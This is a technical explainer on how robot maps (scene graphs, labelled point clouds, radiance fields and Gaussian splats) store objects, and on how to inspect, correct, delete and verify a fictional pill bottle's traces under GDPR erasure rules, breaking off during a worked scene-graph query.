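# Auditing robot memory in scene graphs, neural radiance fields and Gaussian-splatting maps

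## How scene graphs, radiance fields and splat maps store a room

A mobile robot that works in one building for months builds a map of it and keeps the map from day to day. Such maps were first used for navigation. Many newer ones also let the robot handle requests such as "bring me the scissors", so they have to include objects as well as walls and doorways. In a home, the map becomes a record of rooms and belongings, and also of habits if it includes times. An auditor needs to find what the map holds about a particular thing, correct wrong entries, remove an entry on request and check that the removal worked. How hard this is depends largely on the form of the map.

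Robotics researchers describe these maps as memory. *PORTER* (2026), a paper on scene-graph memory split between a robot and the cloud, treats the graphs as a natural basis for robot memory because each object keeps its identity over time and later tasks can query what earlier ones recorded. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the example of DovSG, a system for a robot that drives around and picks things up. Its map supports plain-language requests for an object even after people have moved it.

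Four kinds of map are common. A *scene graph* consists of nodes (buildings, rooms, objects) and edges (relations such as "on" or "inside"), each with stored attributes. A *labelled map* is a grid, point cloud or mesh in which each cell, point or face has a category name or an object number. A *radiance field*, or NeRF, is a learned function that gives the density and colour at any point in the room, and software can use it to render pictures from viewpoints where no camera stood. A *splat map* serves the same purpose but represents the room as up to several million coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Radiance fields and splat maps, together called *dense learned maps*, are made by fitting a model to photographs of one place.

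This section uses a fictional bedroom with a bed, a wardrobe, and a nightstand that holds a lamp and a pill bottle. The bottle is orange, half-transparent plastic, 5 cm wide and 9 cm tall, with a white pharmacy label. A home robot with a colour-and-depth camera has driven through the room several times, and the resident now wants the robot to forget the bottle. The numbers are also fictional, but the data formats come from published systems.

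### The scene graph: one node and its edges

Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026), in *3D Scene Graphs*, a survey of the field, bring its many variants under one definition. A scene graph is a tuple

$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{V}_g, \mathcal{V}_f, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{E}_f, [\mathcal{L}])$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of nodes and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of edges. The function $\mathcal{V}_g$ ties each node to the part of the 3D map that it occupies, $\mathcal{V}_f$ gives each node its attributes, and $\mathcal{E}_f$ does the same for edges. The optional $\mathcal{L}$ assigns nodes to layers, so that objects sit inside rooms and rooms inside a building. Any of these parts may carry a time index. Written out, the bottle's node might look like this:

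| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | obj_0147 |
| Label | pill bottle |
| Position (metres) | (2.10, 0.45, 0.62) |
| Bounding box | from (2.075, 0.425, 0.575) to (2.125, 0.475, 0.665) |
| Caption | "an orange plastic pill bottle with a white label" |
| Embedding | a long vector of numbers: 0.013, −0.041, 0.022, … |
| Time last seen | 6 October 2026, 21:14 |

An edge labeled "on" connects the bottle, obj_0147, to the nightstand, obj_0112. A second edge places the bottle inside the bedroom. The node's embedding is a vector that a model uses to represent the object. The model can turn a phrase into the same kind of vector, so users can search for the node with free text.

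Published systems store different subsets of these fields. *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) gives each object a point cloud, an embedding and a caption, and passes the bounding box and caption to a language model as structured text. *EmbodiedLGR* (2026) uses a lighter design in which each node holds only the label's embedding, the last pose and the time of the last observation. *Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph Construction and Belief-based Planning for Semantic Navigation* (Wu, Chen and Chen, 2026) stores a point cloud, observation times and a description.

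A good deal of machinery stands behind a record like the bottle's. In ConceptGraphs it starts with a frame, meaning a colour image, a depth image and the camera's pose. A segmentation model cuts the image into candidate objects without naming them. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turns each cut-out into an embedding, and the depth image turns its pixels into a small 3D point cloud. The program then compares the new detection with every mapped object that overlaps it in space, adding two scores:

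$$\phi = \phi_{\text{sem}} + \phi_{\text{geo}}, \qquad \phi_{\text{sem}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{new}}^{T}\mathbf{f}_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second is the share of the new points that have a neighbour within 2.5 cm in the old point cloud. The detection joins the object with the highest total if that total exceeds 1.1, and otherwise starts a new node. Neither score can exceed 1, so similar embeddings alone are never enough for a match. If the resident carries the bottle to the bathroom, the robot creates a second node when it next sees the bottle, and the first node stays on the nightstand until something removes it. Similarly, EmbodiedLGR updates a node's pose if the new observation passes a threshold test and otherwise adds another node with the same label embedding, so one physical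 bottle can have several nodes.

When a detection joins an existing object, the object's stored embedding becomes a running average, $(n\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{old}} + \mathbf{f}_{\text{new}})/(n+1)$, where $n$ counts the earlier detections. All detections have equal weight, so after thirty, each contributes a thirtieth of the embedding.

A vision-language model later describes the bottle in the image crops from its ten best views, and a language model condenses the ten descriptions into one caption. To make the edges, the program measures how much each pair of bounding boxes overlaps and prunes the pairs to a spanning tree, a set of links that connects the objects without loops. A language model then names the relation along each link, using the two objects' captions and positions. Human raters checked the graphs of seven indoor scenes and accepted 71 percent of the captions and 88 percent of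 the relations on average. The language model can also propose relations that no camera has observed. Gu and colleagues give "a backpack may be stored in a closet" as an example of what they want from it. An edge in the bedroom could therefore hold a guess about how the resident uses the bottle.

Some graphs store more than objects. *A Scene Graph Backed Approach to Open Set Semantic Mapping* (Günther, Igelbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph with three layers. The top layer holds consolidated objects, the middle layer holds 3D fragments of objects, and the bottom layer holds the camera pose and the 2D outlines of everything segmented in each keyframe (a camera image that the mapping system processes to build or correct the map). The bottom layer therefore contains an outline of the bottle for every keyframe that shows it. In *MessyMem* (2026), a memory for robots that handle household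 objects, nodes also accumulate what the robot learns by acting, such as contents and task history. If the robot has fetched the bottle, the bottle's node may record that.

Even so, a program can look up the bottle's node, obj_0147, print its fields and follow its edges. It can't do this if the bottle never got a node. MessyMem detects objects from a list of prompts. In its real-world tests, the list named only drawer, cup, chair and sock as objects, and MessyMem left out other things on purpose to show the limits of a fixed list. A graph built from that list would have no pill bottle in it, even if the camera saw one.

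### The labelled map: a few tagged points

A labelled map drops the records and tags the geometry directly. Here are five points from the bedroom's point cloud:

| x | y | z | Category | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | pill bottle | 147 |
| 2.12 | 0.45 | 0.63 | pill bottle | 147 |
| 2.10 | 0.45 | 0.66 | pill bottle | 147 |
| 2.05 | 0.40 | 0.57 | nightstand | 112 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 | bed | 98 |

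There is no caption, and the relation "on" is not recorded, although anyone can work it out from the heights. At the 2.5 cm spacing Gu and colleagues use for their point clouds, the bottle's whole visible surface comes to about two dozen points. Only some maps keep the last column, which holds the object numbers. Without those numbers, two pill bottles side by side become one patch of "pill bottle".

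Software can derive such a map from a scene graph. Gu and colleagues start with a list of class names and compute a CLIP embedding of the phrase "an image of" each class. They then give all the points of an object the class whose embedding is closest to the object's own. Every object gets a class, so if the list lacks "pill bottle", a pill bottle's points get the nearest class, perhaps "vase". On Replica, a set of digitised rooms and offices, this procedure reached a mean class accuracy of about 41 percent, the best of the methods they compared that had no special training for the task. A filter on the category column therefore finds only the objects that were labelled correctly.

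### The radiance field: shared network weights

A radiance field contains no list of anything. It is a function: the input is a point in the room and a viewing direction, and the output is a colour and a density. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, implemented it as a fairly small neural network,

$$F_{\Theta}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{d}) = (\mathbf{c}, \sigma)$$

with $\mathbf{x}$ the position, $\mathbf{d}$ the viewing direction, $\mathbf{c}$ the colour as red, green and blue, $\sigma$ the density, and $\Theta$ the network's weights. Density is the chance, per unit of length, that a ray of sight stops at that point. It is near zero in air and very high at a wall. The network computes density from position alone and colour from position and direction together, so the plastic can shine from one side of the bed while the bottle keeps one shape.

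To render a picture, the software sends a ray from the camera through each pixel. It divides the ray's path through the room into equal bins and picks one random point in each, which gives $N$ samples. It then queries the network at every sample and combines the answers:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf{c}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1-\alpha_j)$$

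$C$ is the colour of the pixel. For sample $i$, counted outward from the camera, $\mathbf{c}_i$ is its colour, $\sigma_i$ its density and $\delta_i$ the distance to the next sample. The opacity $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of the ray reaching the sample that the sample stops. The transmittance $T_i$ is the fraction of the ray that gets past all nearer samples. So a sample contributes much to the pixel's colour only if it is opaque and nothing nearer blocks it.

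A ray that passes through the pill bottle and ends at the wall behind, cut down to four samples, works out as follows:

| Sample | Location | $\sigma_i\delta_i$ | $\alpha_i$ | $T_i$ | $T_i\alpha_i$ | Colour (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | air | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | any |
| 2 | front of bottle | 1.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | (0.90, 0.50, 0.10) |
| 3 | back of bottle | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.90, 0.50, 0.10) |
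| 4 | wall | very large | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | (0.80, 0.80, 0.80) |

Multiplying each colour by its weight and adding the results gives a pixel colour of (0.885, 0.545, 0.205), an orange with a little of the grey wall mixed in.

Training compares the results of the same calculation with the photographs. At each step, the software renders 4,096 rays picked at random from all the pixels in all the images, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the rendered and true colours. Mildenhall and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 steps per scene, which took one to two days on a graphics processor of the time. The only inputs are the images, the camera poses and the bounds of the scene, so the network receives no labels for objects such as a bottle.

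Two additions make fine detail possible, which matters for something as small as a pharmacy label. Networks of this kind tend to blur rapid changes in colour, so the software first expands each coordinate $p$ into sines and cosines, from $\sin(\pi p)$ and $\cos(\pi p)$ up to $\sin(2^9\pi p)$ and $\cos(2^9\pi p)$, so that two nearby points can give the network very different inputs. The software also renders in two passes. A coarse network samples 64 points per ray, and a fine network then evaluates the same 64 plus 128 more, placed where the coarse pass found something visible. That makes 256 queries per ray, or about 164 million for an 800 by 800 pixel picture.

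Each of those queries runs through the same two networks, whose weights take up 5 megabytes for a whole scene, less than the input photographs. That is about 1.2 million weights at four bytes each, and no group of them stores only the pill bottle. The layers are fully connected, so a weight that helps produce the bottle's orange can also affect the colour of the wardrobe, which makes a single object hard to delete. Mildenhall and colleagues described a related problem in their conclusion, writing that grids and meshes let people reason about where a rendering will fail, but that it was unclear how to do so for a scene encoded in network weights.

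### The splat map: hundreds of unlabelled Gaussians

A splat map keeps the rendering sum and drops the network. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, replaced the function with a long list of soft-edged ellipsoids, which they call 3D Gaussians because each one fades outward along a bell curve. One Gaussian on the side of the bottle could have these values:

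| Parameter | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centre $\mu$ | 3 | (2.121, 0.452, 0.631) |
| Rotation, as a quaternion $q$ | 4 | (0.98, 0.00, 0.17, 0.10) |
| Scale $s$ along its three axes | 3 | 4 mm, 3 mm, 0.5 mm |
| Opacity $o$ | 1 | 0.90 |
| Colour, as spherical-harmonic coefficients | 48 | 16 each for red, green and blue |

Each Gaussian is stored as 59 numbers. Its rotation and scale, converted to matrices $R$ and $S$, determine its shape through the covariance $\Sigma = RSS^{T}R^{T}$. Its strength at a point $\mathbf{x}$ is $e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\mu)}$, which equals 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls towards 0 away from it. Kerbl and colleagues store rotation and scale separately because adjusting the covariance directly could easily produce a matrix that doesn't describe an ellipsoid.

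Spherical harmonics are a standard family of patterns over the viewing directions around a point. The first is constant and supplies the base colour, here orange. The other fifteen add changes with direction, such as a bright streak on the plastic visible from the door but not from the bed.

For rendering, the software projects every Gaussian onto the image, where it becomes a flat, soft-edged ellipse, and sorts the ellipses by depth. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *3D Gaussian Splatting in Robotics*, write the opacity of Gaussian $i$ at a pixel as

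$$\alpha_i = o_i \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{x}'-\mu_i')^{T}\,\Sigma_i'^{-1}(\mathbf{x}'-\mu_i')\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the pixel's position and $\mu_i'$ and $\Sigma_i'$ are the projected centre and covariance. The pixel's colour is then $C = \sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf{c}_i$, the same sum as before, with $T_i$ again the product of $(1-\alpha_j)$ over everything in front. Suppose that the pixel lies 0.71 standard deviations from the centre of the Gaussian in the table. The exponential is then about 0.78, and 0.90 times 0.78 gives an opacity of 0.70. If a second Gaussian at the back of the bottle has an opacity of 0.50 at that pixel and the wall is solid, the weights are once more 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and the pixel comes out the same orange. What differs is where the terms come from. A radiance field computes them at sampled points by running a network, and a splat map reads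 them off a list. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Guided Progressive Object Removal with Gaussian Splatting*, still use essentially this description of a Gaussian and the identical sum in a recent method for taking objects out of scenes.

The list of Gaussians grows during fitting. The software places a Gaussian on each of the sparse 3D points it found when working out the camera positions, then adjusts all the parameters until the renderings match the photographs. Every hundred steps, it finds the Gaussians for which a small change in position would still change the error a lot, copies the small ones and splits the large ones in two. It also deletes any that have become almost transparent. The real scenes that Kerbl and colleagues tested ended with one to five million Gaussians.

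The number of Gaussians that make up a pill bottle depends on its surface, since a few large ones can cover a plain area but printed text needs many small ones. If the bottle takes 400 Gaussians, at 59 numbers each and four bytes a number, it occupies about 94 kilobytes, in a file that averaged between 411 and 734 megabytes on the three datasets of real scenes. Unlike the radiance field, the splat map stores the bottle in particular entries, each with a position, but none of the 59 numbers is a name or an object number. The fitting compares only pixels, so nothing confines a Gaussian to a single object, and one at the base of the bottle may well colour part of the nightstand too.

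Kerbl and colleagues describe radiance fields that fall between a network and a list. InstantNGP combines a grid of stored values with a smaller network, while Plenoxels uses a sparse 3D grid and no network. Plenoxels stores the bottle's density and colour in the grid cells at the bottle's location. An auditor who is told that a map is a radiance field therefore still has to ask which design it uses. Some dense learned maps, whether radiance fields or splat maps, also store features copied from an image-text model so that people can search the maps with words. These are called *feature-distilled maps*.

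### From research prototypes to working robots

Scene graphs, radiance fields and splat maps developed separately and have only recently been brought together. Günther and colleagues trace the scene graph to Armeni and colleagues, who in 2019 organised buildings, rooms and objects into a layered graph, and to Rosinol and colleagues, who in 2020 added moving agents such as people. *Hydra* (2022), by Hughes, Chang and Carlone, made it possible to build the graph in real time from a robot's sensors. The system could detect rooms but could not yet label them as kitchens or bedrooms. A longer paper on the same system, *Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (2023), reports running it on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot with an onboard computer. ConceptGraphs then removed the fixed list of categories. This helped audits by letting a node carry a caption as specific as "pill bottle with a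 white label", but it also put far more personal detail into the graph.

Dense learned maps came from computer graphics, where the aim in 2020 was to produce convincing new views of a scene. Robotics adopted the method later. *Distilled Feature Fields Enable Few-Shot Language-Guided Manipulation* (2023) used a radiance field, with its density and colour networks, in a system that let a robot grasp objects from verbal instructions. Slow training and rendering were the obstacle. In the comparison by Kerbl and colleagues, the best radiance field of the day took 48 hours to train and several seconds to render one image, while splatting reached similar quality after 27 to 42 minutes of training and rendered more than 130 images a second. Zhu and colleagues write that splats interest robotics researchers because of this speed and because a splat map is an explicit list.

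Recent robot systems use both scene graphs and splat maps. Günther and colleagues tested their scene graph on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot, with 440 camera frames of a real building. Their software also outputs a labelled map that assigns every point to a numbered object, and these numbered regions were less clean on the robot's data than in simulation. *GaussMemory* (2026) stores a robot arm's scene memory as up to about 32,000 Gaussians. The model that chooses the arm's movements reads the Gaussians directly, without rendering them, and learned rules decide which ones to change, add or prune at each update. *Gaussian Episodic Memory for Long-Term Spatiotemporal Reasoning* (2026) cites GSMem (2026), which uses a splat map as persistent spatial memory for exploration, and GS-LTS (2025), which adapts a splat map over time for service robots. *A Survey of Spatial Memory Representations for Efficient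 Robot Navigation* (2026) lists HAMMER (2025), in which several different robots contribute to splat maps with semantic content, so a map can include a bottle that the household's own robot never photographed.

### The four audit tasks

*Inspecting* a map means establishing whether it holds the pill bottle, where it places the bottle, what else it records about it, and which images the entry came from. Identifying those images requires a provenance record, which gives the image, time and model behind each entry. Inspection also has to cover absence. If three in ten captions are wrong, a search of the node labels for "pill bottle" that returns nothing is only weak evidence that the bottle is absent.

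*Correcting* a map means changing an entry that is false or out of date and leaving the rest as it was. For example, the caption may describe the bottle as a glue stick, or someone may have moved the bottle to the bathroom while its old node remains on the nightstand.

To *delete* is to remove the chosen item and nothing else. In the weaker sense, the bottle no longer appears in a query or a rendered view. In the stronger sense, called *exact deletion*, the map becomes what it would have been had the robot never used the deleted data. Even in a scene graph, a deletion can meet the weaker standard without meeting the stronger one. An image crop of the nightstand also shows what stands on it, so the nightstand's caption may read "a small wooden table with a pill bottle", and removing obj_0147 leaves that caption unchanged.

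To *verify* a deletion is to test, separately from the deletion itself, whether anyone who has the edited map can still recognise or locate the bottle. Any trace that allows this is a *residual*. The nightstand's caption is a text residual. In a splat map, a residual could be a bottle-shaped gap in the wall behind where the bottle stood, or a faint orange ring on the nightstand where the selection missed a few Gaussians.

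## Setting the question and finding every copy of the memory

When a resident asks a home robot's operator to make the robot forget a pill bottle, the request doesn't define what would count as forgetting, and the operator may not know how many copies of the memory exist. An audit settles both points before anyone edits the map.

### Who asks, and for what

The resident wants to know whether the robot's software still holds any information about the bottle. The operator is the company that runs the software and stores the maps. It has to delete that information without stopping the robot from working in the bedroom, and may later have to prove that it did.

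An incident investigator, by contrast, often wants old data kept. If the robot brought the resident the wrong medicine on the evening of 6 October, the investigator needs the map as it stood that evening, the images used to build it, and the output of the planner, the program that chooses the robot's next action. The current map may not help. In *MessyMem*, for example, a new observation overwrites the old value of an object's property, and only the saved images preserve the earlier state. An auditor should therefore ask about unresolved accidents and disputes before deleting anything.

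The request also needs narrowing, because "the bottle" could mean the plastic object, the words on its label, or the fact that someone keeps medicine by the bed. A workable version might be "Remove the orange bottle that stood on the bedroom nightstand between 1 September and 6 October, its label, and any statement that medicine was there, from every store the operator controls, but keep the nightstand and the lamp."

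### Four standards of deletion

The weakest standard requires only that the planner stop using the entry. The operator sets a flag on the bottle's node, obj_0147, and the robot stops fetching the bottle, but every field of the node is still on the disk.

A stricter standard requires that the bottle no longer appear in search results or rendered pictures. In a splat map, the operator can achieve this by setting the opacity of the bottle's Gaussians to zero. But their positions and colours stay in the file, so anyone can restore the bottle by raising the opacity.

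The next standard is that no model can recognise the bottle. A program with full access to the edited map should do no better at detecting or locating a bottle than it would with a map of a bedroom that never had one. A pass depends on which programs the tester tried, so it means little without a list of them.

Exact deletion can be written as a formula. Let $A$ be the program that builds the map, $D$ all the data it used, and $D_b$ the part to forget. The edited map $M'$ meets the standard if

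$$M' \sim A(D \setminus D_b)$$

where $\sim$ means "has the same probability distribution as". The definition needs probabilities because many map-building programs, radiance-field training among them, use random numbers. Two runs on the same photographs then end with different weights, and comparing files byte by byte can't settle the matter.

Choosing $D_b$ is harder than writing the formula. If it includes every image that shows the bottle, the map may lose most of its views of the nightstand. If it includes only the bottle's pixels, the bottle's shadow and its reflection in the lamp remain in the data. And if a detector missed the bottle in a few images, those images remain in $D$, and a map rebuilt from them can contain a faint bottle and still meet the definition of exact deletion. Because exact deletion doesn't guarantee that the bottle is unrecognisable, a careful request should include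 both requirements.

All four describe the map. A folder of photographs next to the map needs its own check.

### What the right to erasure settles

In the EU, the resident can rely on Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It lets a person require a *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase data about them if one of six grounds applies. Two of the grounds fit the bottle well. The controller may no longer need the data for the purpose it collected them for, or the person may have withdrawn consent and there is no other legal ground for the processing.

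Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a map stored under a customer's account would normally qualify. The bottle may also fall under the stricter rules for health data, which includes personal data that reveal something about a person's health status. A legible pharmacy label can do that, but it is less clear whether an orange cylinder with no readable label does. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

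The regulation exempts a private person's purely personal or household activity. If a resident's robot keeps its map on a disk at home and no company is involved, the resident therefore has no controller to write to. A company that stores the same map on its servers can't use this exemption for its own processing.

The controller has one month to report what it has done about a request, and can extend that by two months for complex cases. It can refuse to erase data it needs for a legal claim, which matters if the robot did bring the wrong medicine. The resident may then want *restriction* under Article 18 instead. The European Union's text defines restriction as marking stored data to limit their future processing, which is close to putting a flag on obj_0147. Because restriction and erasure are separate rights, an operator that only sets the flag has a weak claim to have erased anything.

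Article 4 contains 26 definitions, but none of them defines erasure. So although Article 17 seems to rule out the weakest of the four standards, it doesn't specify which of the other three applies.

Other articles help with the audit. Under Article 15, the resident can obtain a copy of the data and ask who received them, which gives the auditor a first draft of the inventory. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the operator may have to blur a guest who appears in a keyframe. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 5 makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows the regulation's principles, so it needs a record to support any claim that it deleted the data.

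These provisions date from 2016, so an auditor should check EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, for amendments before relying on a deadline or an exception. Britain has its own version, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679, Article 17* (2016), which the official legislation site lists as up to date to 2 July 2026. An operator with customers in both Britain and the EU has to follow both versions.

### When a trained map counts as anonymous

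An operator could argue that a trained map contains no personal data, only network weights or Gaussians. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered a general form of this argument in *Opinion 28/2024*. Ireland's authority had requested the opinion, which the EDPB announced in December 2024.

According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, the EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could either identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it or extract that data from it. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* adds that authorities should judge each model separately and consider, among other things, whether anyone can single out a person.

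A dense learned map of a home would probably fail this test. Anyone with the splat map of the bedroom can render a new picture of the nightstand. If the operator stores the map under the resident's name, identifying the resident takes one lookup. A regulator might also skip the anonymity question and treat the map as an ordinary file of personal data, like a folder of photographs.

The test applies to a whole model, which limits its use for a single item. The bedroom map could still be personal data after a perfect deletion of the bottle, because the wardrobe and the bed are still there. The resident therefore can't tell from the result whether the bottle has gone. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the EDPB also left special-category data, which includes health data such as the pharmacy label, outside the opinion's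 scope.

### Taking the inventory

A chain of programs produces the map file, and each program may save data of its own. The auditor follows one camera image through the chain and records what each program saves, where, for how long, which other machines receive it, and how to find the bottle in it. The checklist should include the map file, keyframes, object crops, embeddings, captions, retraining buffers, logs, cloud copies and backups.

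Documentation may leave out some copies of the memory, so it is worth testing for them. The auditor places a mug printed with an invented word in a test room, drives the robot past it, and then searches every disk for the word and for pictures of the mug. Recording network traffic during the run shows which outside servers received data, even if the content is encrypted.

Images are the hardest store to search, because the software may have saved a picture of the bottle without ever labelling it. A search by geometry gets around this. The auditor takes the bottle's position from its node, (2.10, 0.45, 0.62), and converts it into the coordinates $(X, Y, Z)$ of the camera that took each image, with $X$ pointing right, $Y$ down and $Z$ forward. The bottle then lands on the pixel

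$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image. Suppose the bottle is 1.5 m ahead of the camera, 0.30 m to the right and 0.20 m down, and the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and takes 1280 by 720 images. The bottle lands at (760, 440), inside the image, and covers about 20 by 36 pixels, which is probably too small for anyone to read the label. From 0.4 m away it would cover 75 by 135.

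The auditor lists every image whose frame includes the bottle's position, for a person to check. If the system also saved depth images, the auditor can remove images in which something blocked the view. A depth of 0.9 m at the bottle's expected pixel, for example, means that something stood in front of it. If the resident moved the bottle, the auditor has to repeat the search for each known position.

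Two recent systems differ in the maps they contain. *OGScene3D* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a splat map and a scene graph together while a robot explores, whereas *MessyMem* has a scene graph but no dense map.

| Store | OGScene3D | MessyMem |
|---|---|---|
| Map file | Gaussians, each with a label number and a confidence; graph nodes and edges | Graph nodes with position, properties, contents and task history |
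| Keyframes | Selected colour and depth images, with viewpoints | Full-size colour images and thumbnails, with metadata |
| Object crops | One crop with surroundings and up to three cut-outs per object | No crops per object, but collages of images around each action |
| Embeddings | None in the Gaussians; CLIP is used to score captions | None in the nodes; matching relies on labels and positions |
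| Captions | One sentence and a short tag per object | Labels and captions on keyframes; written reasons on properties |
| Retraining buffer | The selected images above, reused every six keyframes | None, as the map has no learned weights |
| Logs | Prompts and replies, if the operator saves them | Task history, past actions and plans |
| Cloud copies | Images and text sent to GPT-4o | Images and graph data, if an outside company hosts the model |
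| Backups | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |

### OGScene3D's buffer and crops

OGScene3D keeps a memory buffer of past frames so that it can improve its labels later. It turns each new keyframe's depth image into 3D points, then computes the fraction of points that lie within the view of the most recent frame in the buffer ($R_{\text{in}}$) and the fraction that lie close to a point from any frame in the buffer ($R_{\text{overlap}}$). It adds the keyframe to the buffer only if both fractions are below 0.5.

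The robot will therefore probably add the first good view of the bedroom corner to the buffer, because no earlier frame covers that corner, and leave out most later views. The buffer may then hold only one picture of the corner, which is also its only picture of the pill bottle. Zhu and colleagues describe rules for adding frames but none for removing them, so the picture stays after the resident takes the bottle away.

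The buffer also keeps changing the map. Every six keyframes, the program compares the labels in the map with the buffered images. If a Gaussian's label disagrees with an old image, its confidence $c$ falls to

$$c' = c - P_1(1-P_2)\,c$$

where $P_1$ measures how well the map's labels match that image overall and $P_2$ how much the Gaussian contributes to the rendered labels. Suppose the operator deletes the bottle's Gaussians but forgets the buffer, and the program counts the old picture of the bottle as a disagreement with the bare nightstand. With $P_1 = 0.6$ and $P_2 = 0.5$, each pass multiplies the confidence by 0.7. A nightstand Gaussian that starts at 0.80 drops to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. Below 0.3 the program treats the label as unreliable and may replace it with a neighbour's. A forgotten image could in this way leave a patch of odd confidence values where the bottle stood.

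But the operator has a good reason to keep the buffer. On Replica, Zhu and colleagues report that the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from about 25 to 36 percent when they used old frames this way. Their example is a wall switch that the segmentation model missed from a distance. A pill bottle is another small object of the kind that benefits.

To caption each object, the program sends GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the largest crop that includes the surroundings and the three largest cut-outs that blank out everything except the object. When it updates a node, it gives priority to pictures in which the object appears larger, which also makes a pharmacy label easier to read.

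The fictional bedroom has five objects, so the first round of captions uses up to 20 images. The bottle appears in its own four images and probably in the background of the nightstand and lamp images. Deleting the bottle's entry, obj_0147, along with its four images would leave the nightstand and lamp images in place.

These images also leave the robot, because GPT-4o runs on remote servers. Zhu and colleagues tested the system on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and write that a laptop performed all the computations. An auditor who relied on that description alone would miss the outside recipient. The operator has to find out how long that recipient keeps its inputs and, where Article 19 applies, tell it about the erasure.

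### MessyMem's keyframes

*MessyMem* shows why an auditor can't check only the graph. In one test, the robot had to go to "John's cup" in an office with an orange cup and a green one. John's name was printed on the orange cup but didn't appear in the graph. The robot succeeded in all five trials when it could retrieve old keyframes, and its average score fell to 0.60 when it couldn't. Someone who printed the whole graph would have found both cups but not the name. An auditor could miss a resident's name on a pharmacy label in the same way.

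In a simulated kitchen, the system saved a median of 9,669 keyframes in a run of just over three hours. A person who spent two seconds on each would need more than five hours to check them all. The system also kept using old images, and half of the time it went back to images more than an hour old.

Each keyframe has a timestamp, the camera's name, the robot's pose, links to graph nodes and sometimes a label or caption, so the auditor can start with the frames linked to the nightstand. But the links only lead to objects that have nodes, so pictures of a pill bottle that has no node would be linked to whatever furniture was in view. The geometric search can help find these pictures, but only if the auditor can reconstruct the camera's position. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the pose of the robot's base isn't enough to locate it.

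Suppose the robot opens the nightstand's drawer to look for a sock. The software saves images from before, during and after the action, plus the most informative one, and keeps them all even if they look alike. It stores each of these keyframes, up to four in all, as a full-size image and a thumbnail, so opening the drawer can leave eight pictures that may show the bottle on top of the nightstand.

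If the bottle is inside the drawer, a vision-language model also records it in text, using the images to add it to the drawer's list of contents with a description and a short reason. The model is instructed to use labels as specific as the evidence allows, so "pill bottle" can appear in the drawer's node even though the bottle has no node of its own. A search limited to node labels would miss it.

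The planner's output can contain the same fact. In the simulated tests, the planner's instructions require it to write the answer into its plan when a user asks where something is. A plan saved in September might therefore include a sentence about a pill bottle on the nightstand, in a log nobody considers part of the map.

### Backups and the deletion record

Both systems are research prototypes, and their papers don't cover backups. A commercial operator will probably keep backups, and restoring one would bring back the deleted data about the bottle. The usual remedy is to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restore. That list should contain the identifier obj_0147, the dates and the stores searched, but not the words "pill bottle", because they would make the list another record of the resident's medicine.

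## Reading a scene graph or labelled map

After completing the inventory, the auditor can open the map. Each node in a scene graph is a record with named fields that anyone can print, which is why scene graphs are considered readable. But a chain of machine-learning models filled in those fields, and a printout doesn't show which entries are wrong or what the models missed.

### From the full list to one bottle

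The auditor works on a copy of the graph, since in some systems a search adds entries to the map. The first step is to print every node without any filter and count those that lack a label, a room or a time, because the later filters would silently drop them. The auditor then narrows the list. If the operator can export the nodes as a database table, a query for bottles in the bedroom might look like this:

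```
SELECT id, label, caption, last_seen
FROM   nodes
WHERE  room = 'bedroom'
  AND  last_seen >= '2026-09-01'
  AND  (label LIKE '%bottle%' OR caption LIKE '%bottle%');
```

In the fictional bedroom, it returns two rows:

| id | label | caption | last_seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| obj_0147 | pill bottle | an orange plastic pill bottle with a white label | 6 October 2026, 21:14 |
| obj_0112 | nightstand | a small wooden table with a pill bottle | 6 October 2026, 21:14 |

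Searching only the labels would have missed the nightstand's caption. If a node stores only the last sighting, the auditor can't use the time filter to tell whether the bottle was already there on 1 September.

A search for names also misses a bottle stored under another name. The auditor therefore lists every node whose centre lies within 30 cm of the bottle's position:

| id | label | distance |
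|---|---|---|
| obj_0147 | pill bottle | 0.00 m |
| obj_0163 | glue stick | 0.02 m |
| obj_0115 | lamp | 0.20 m |

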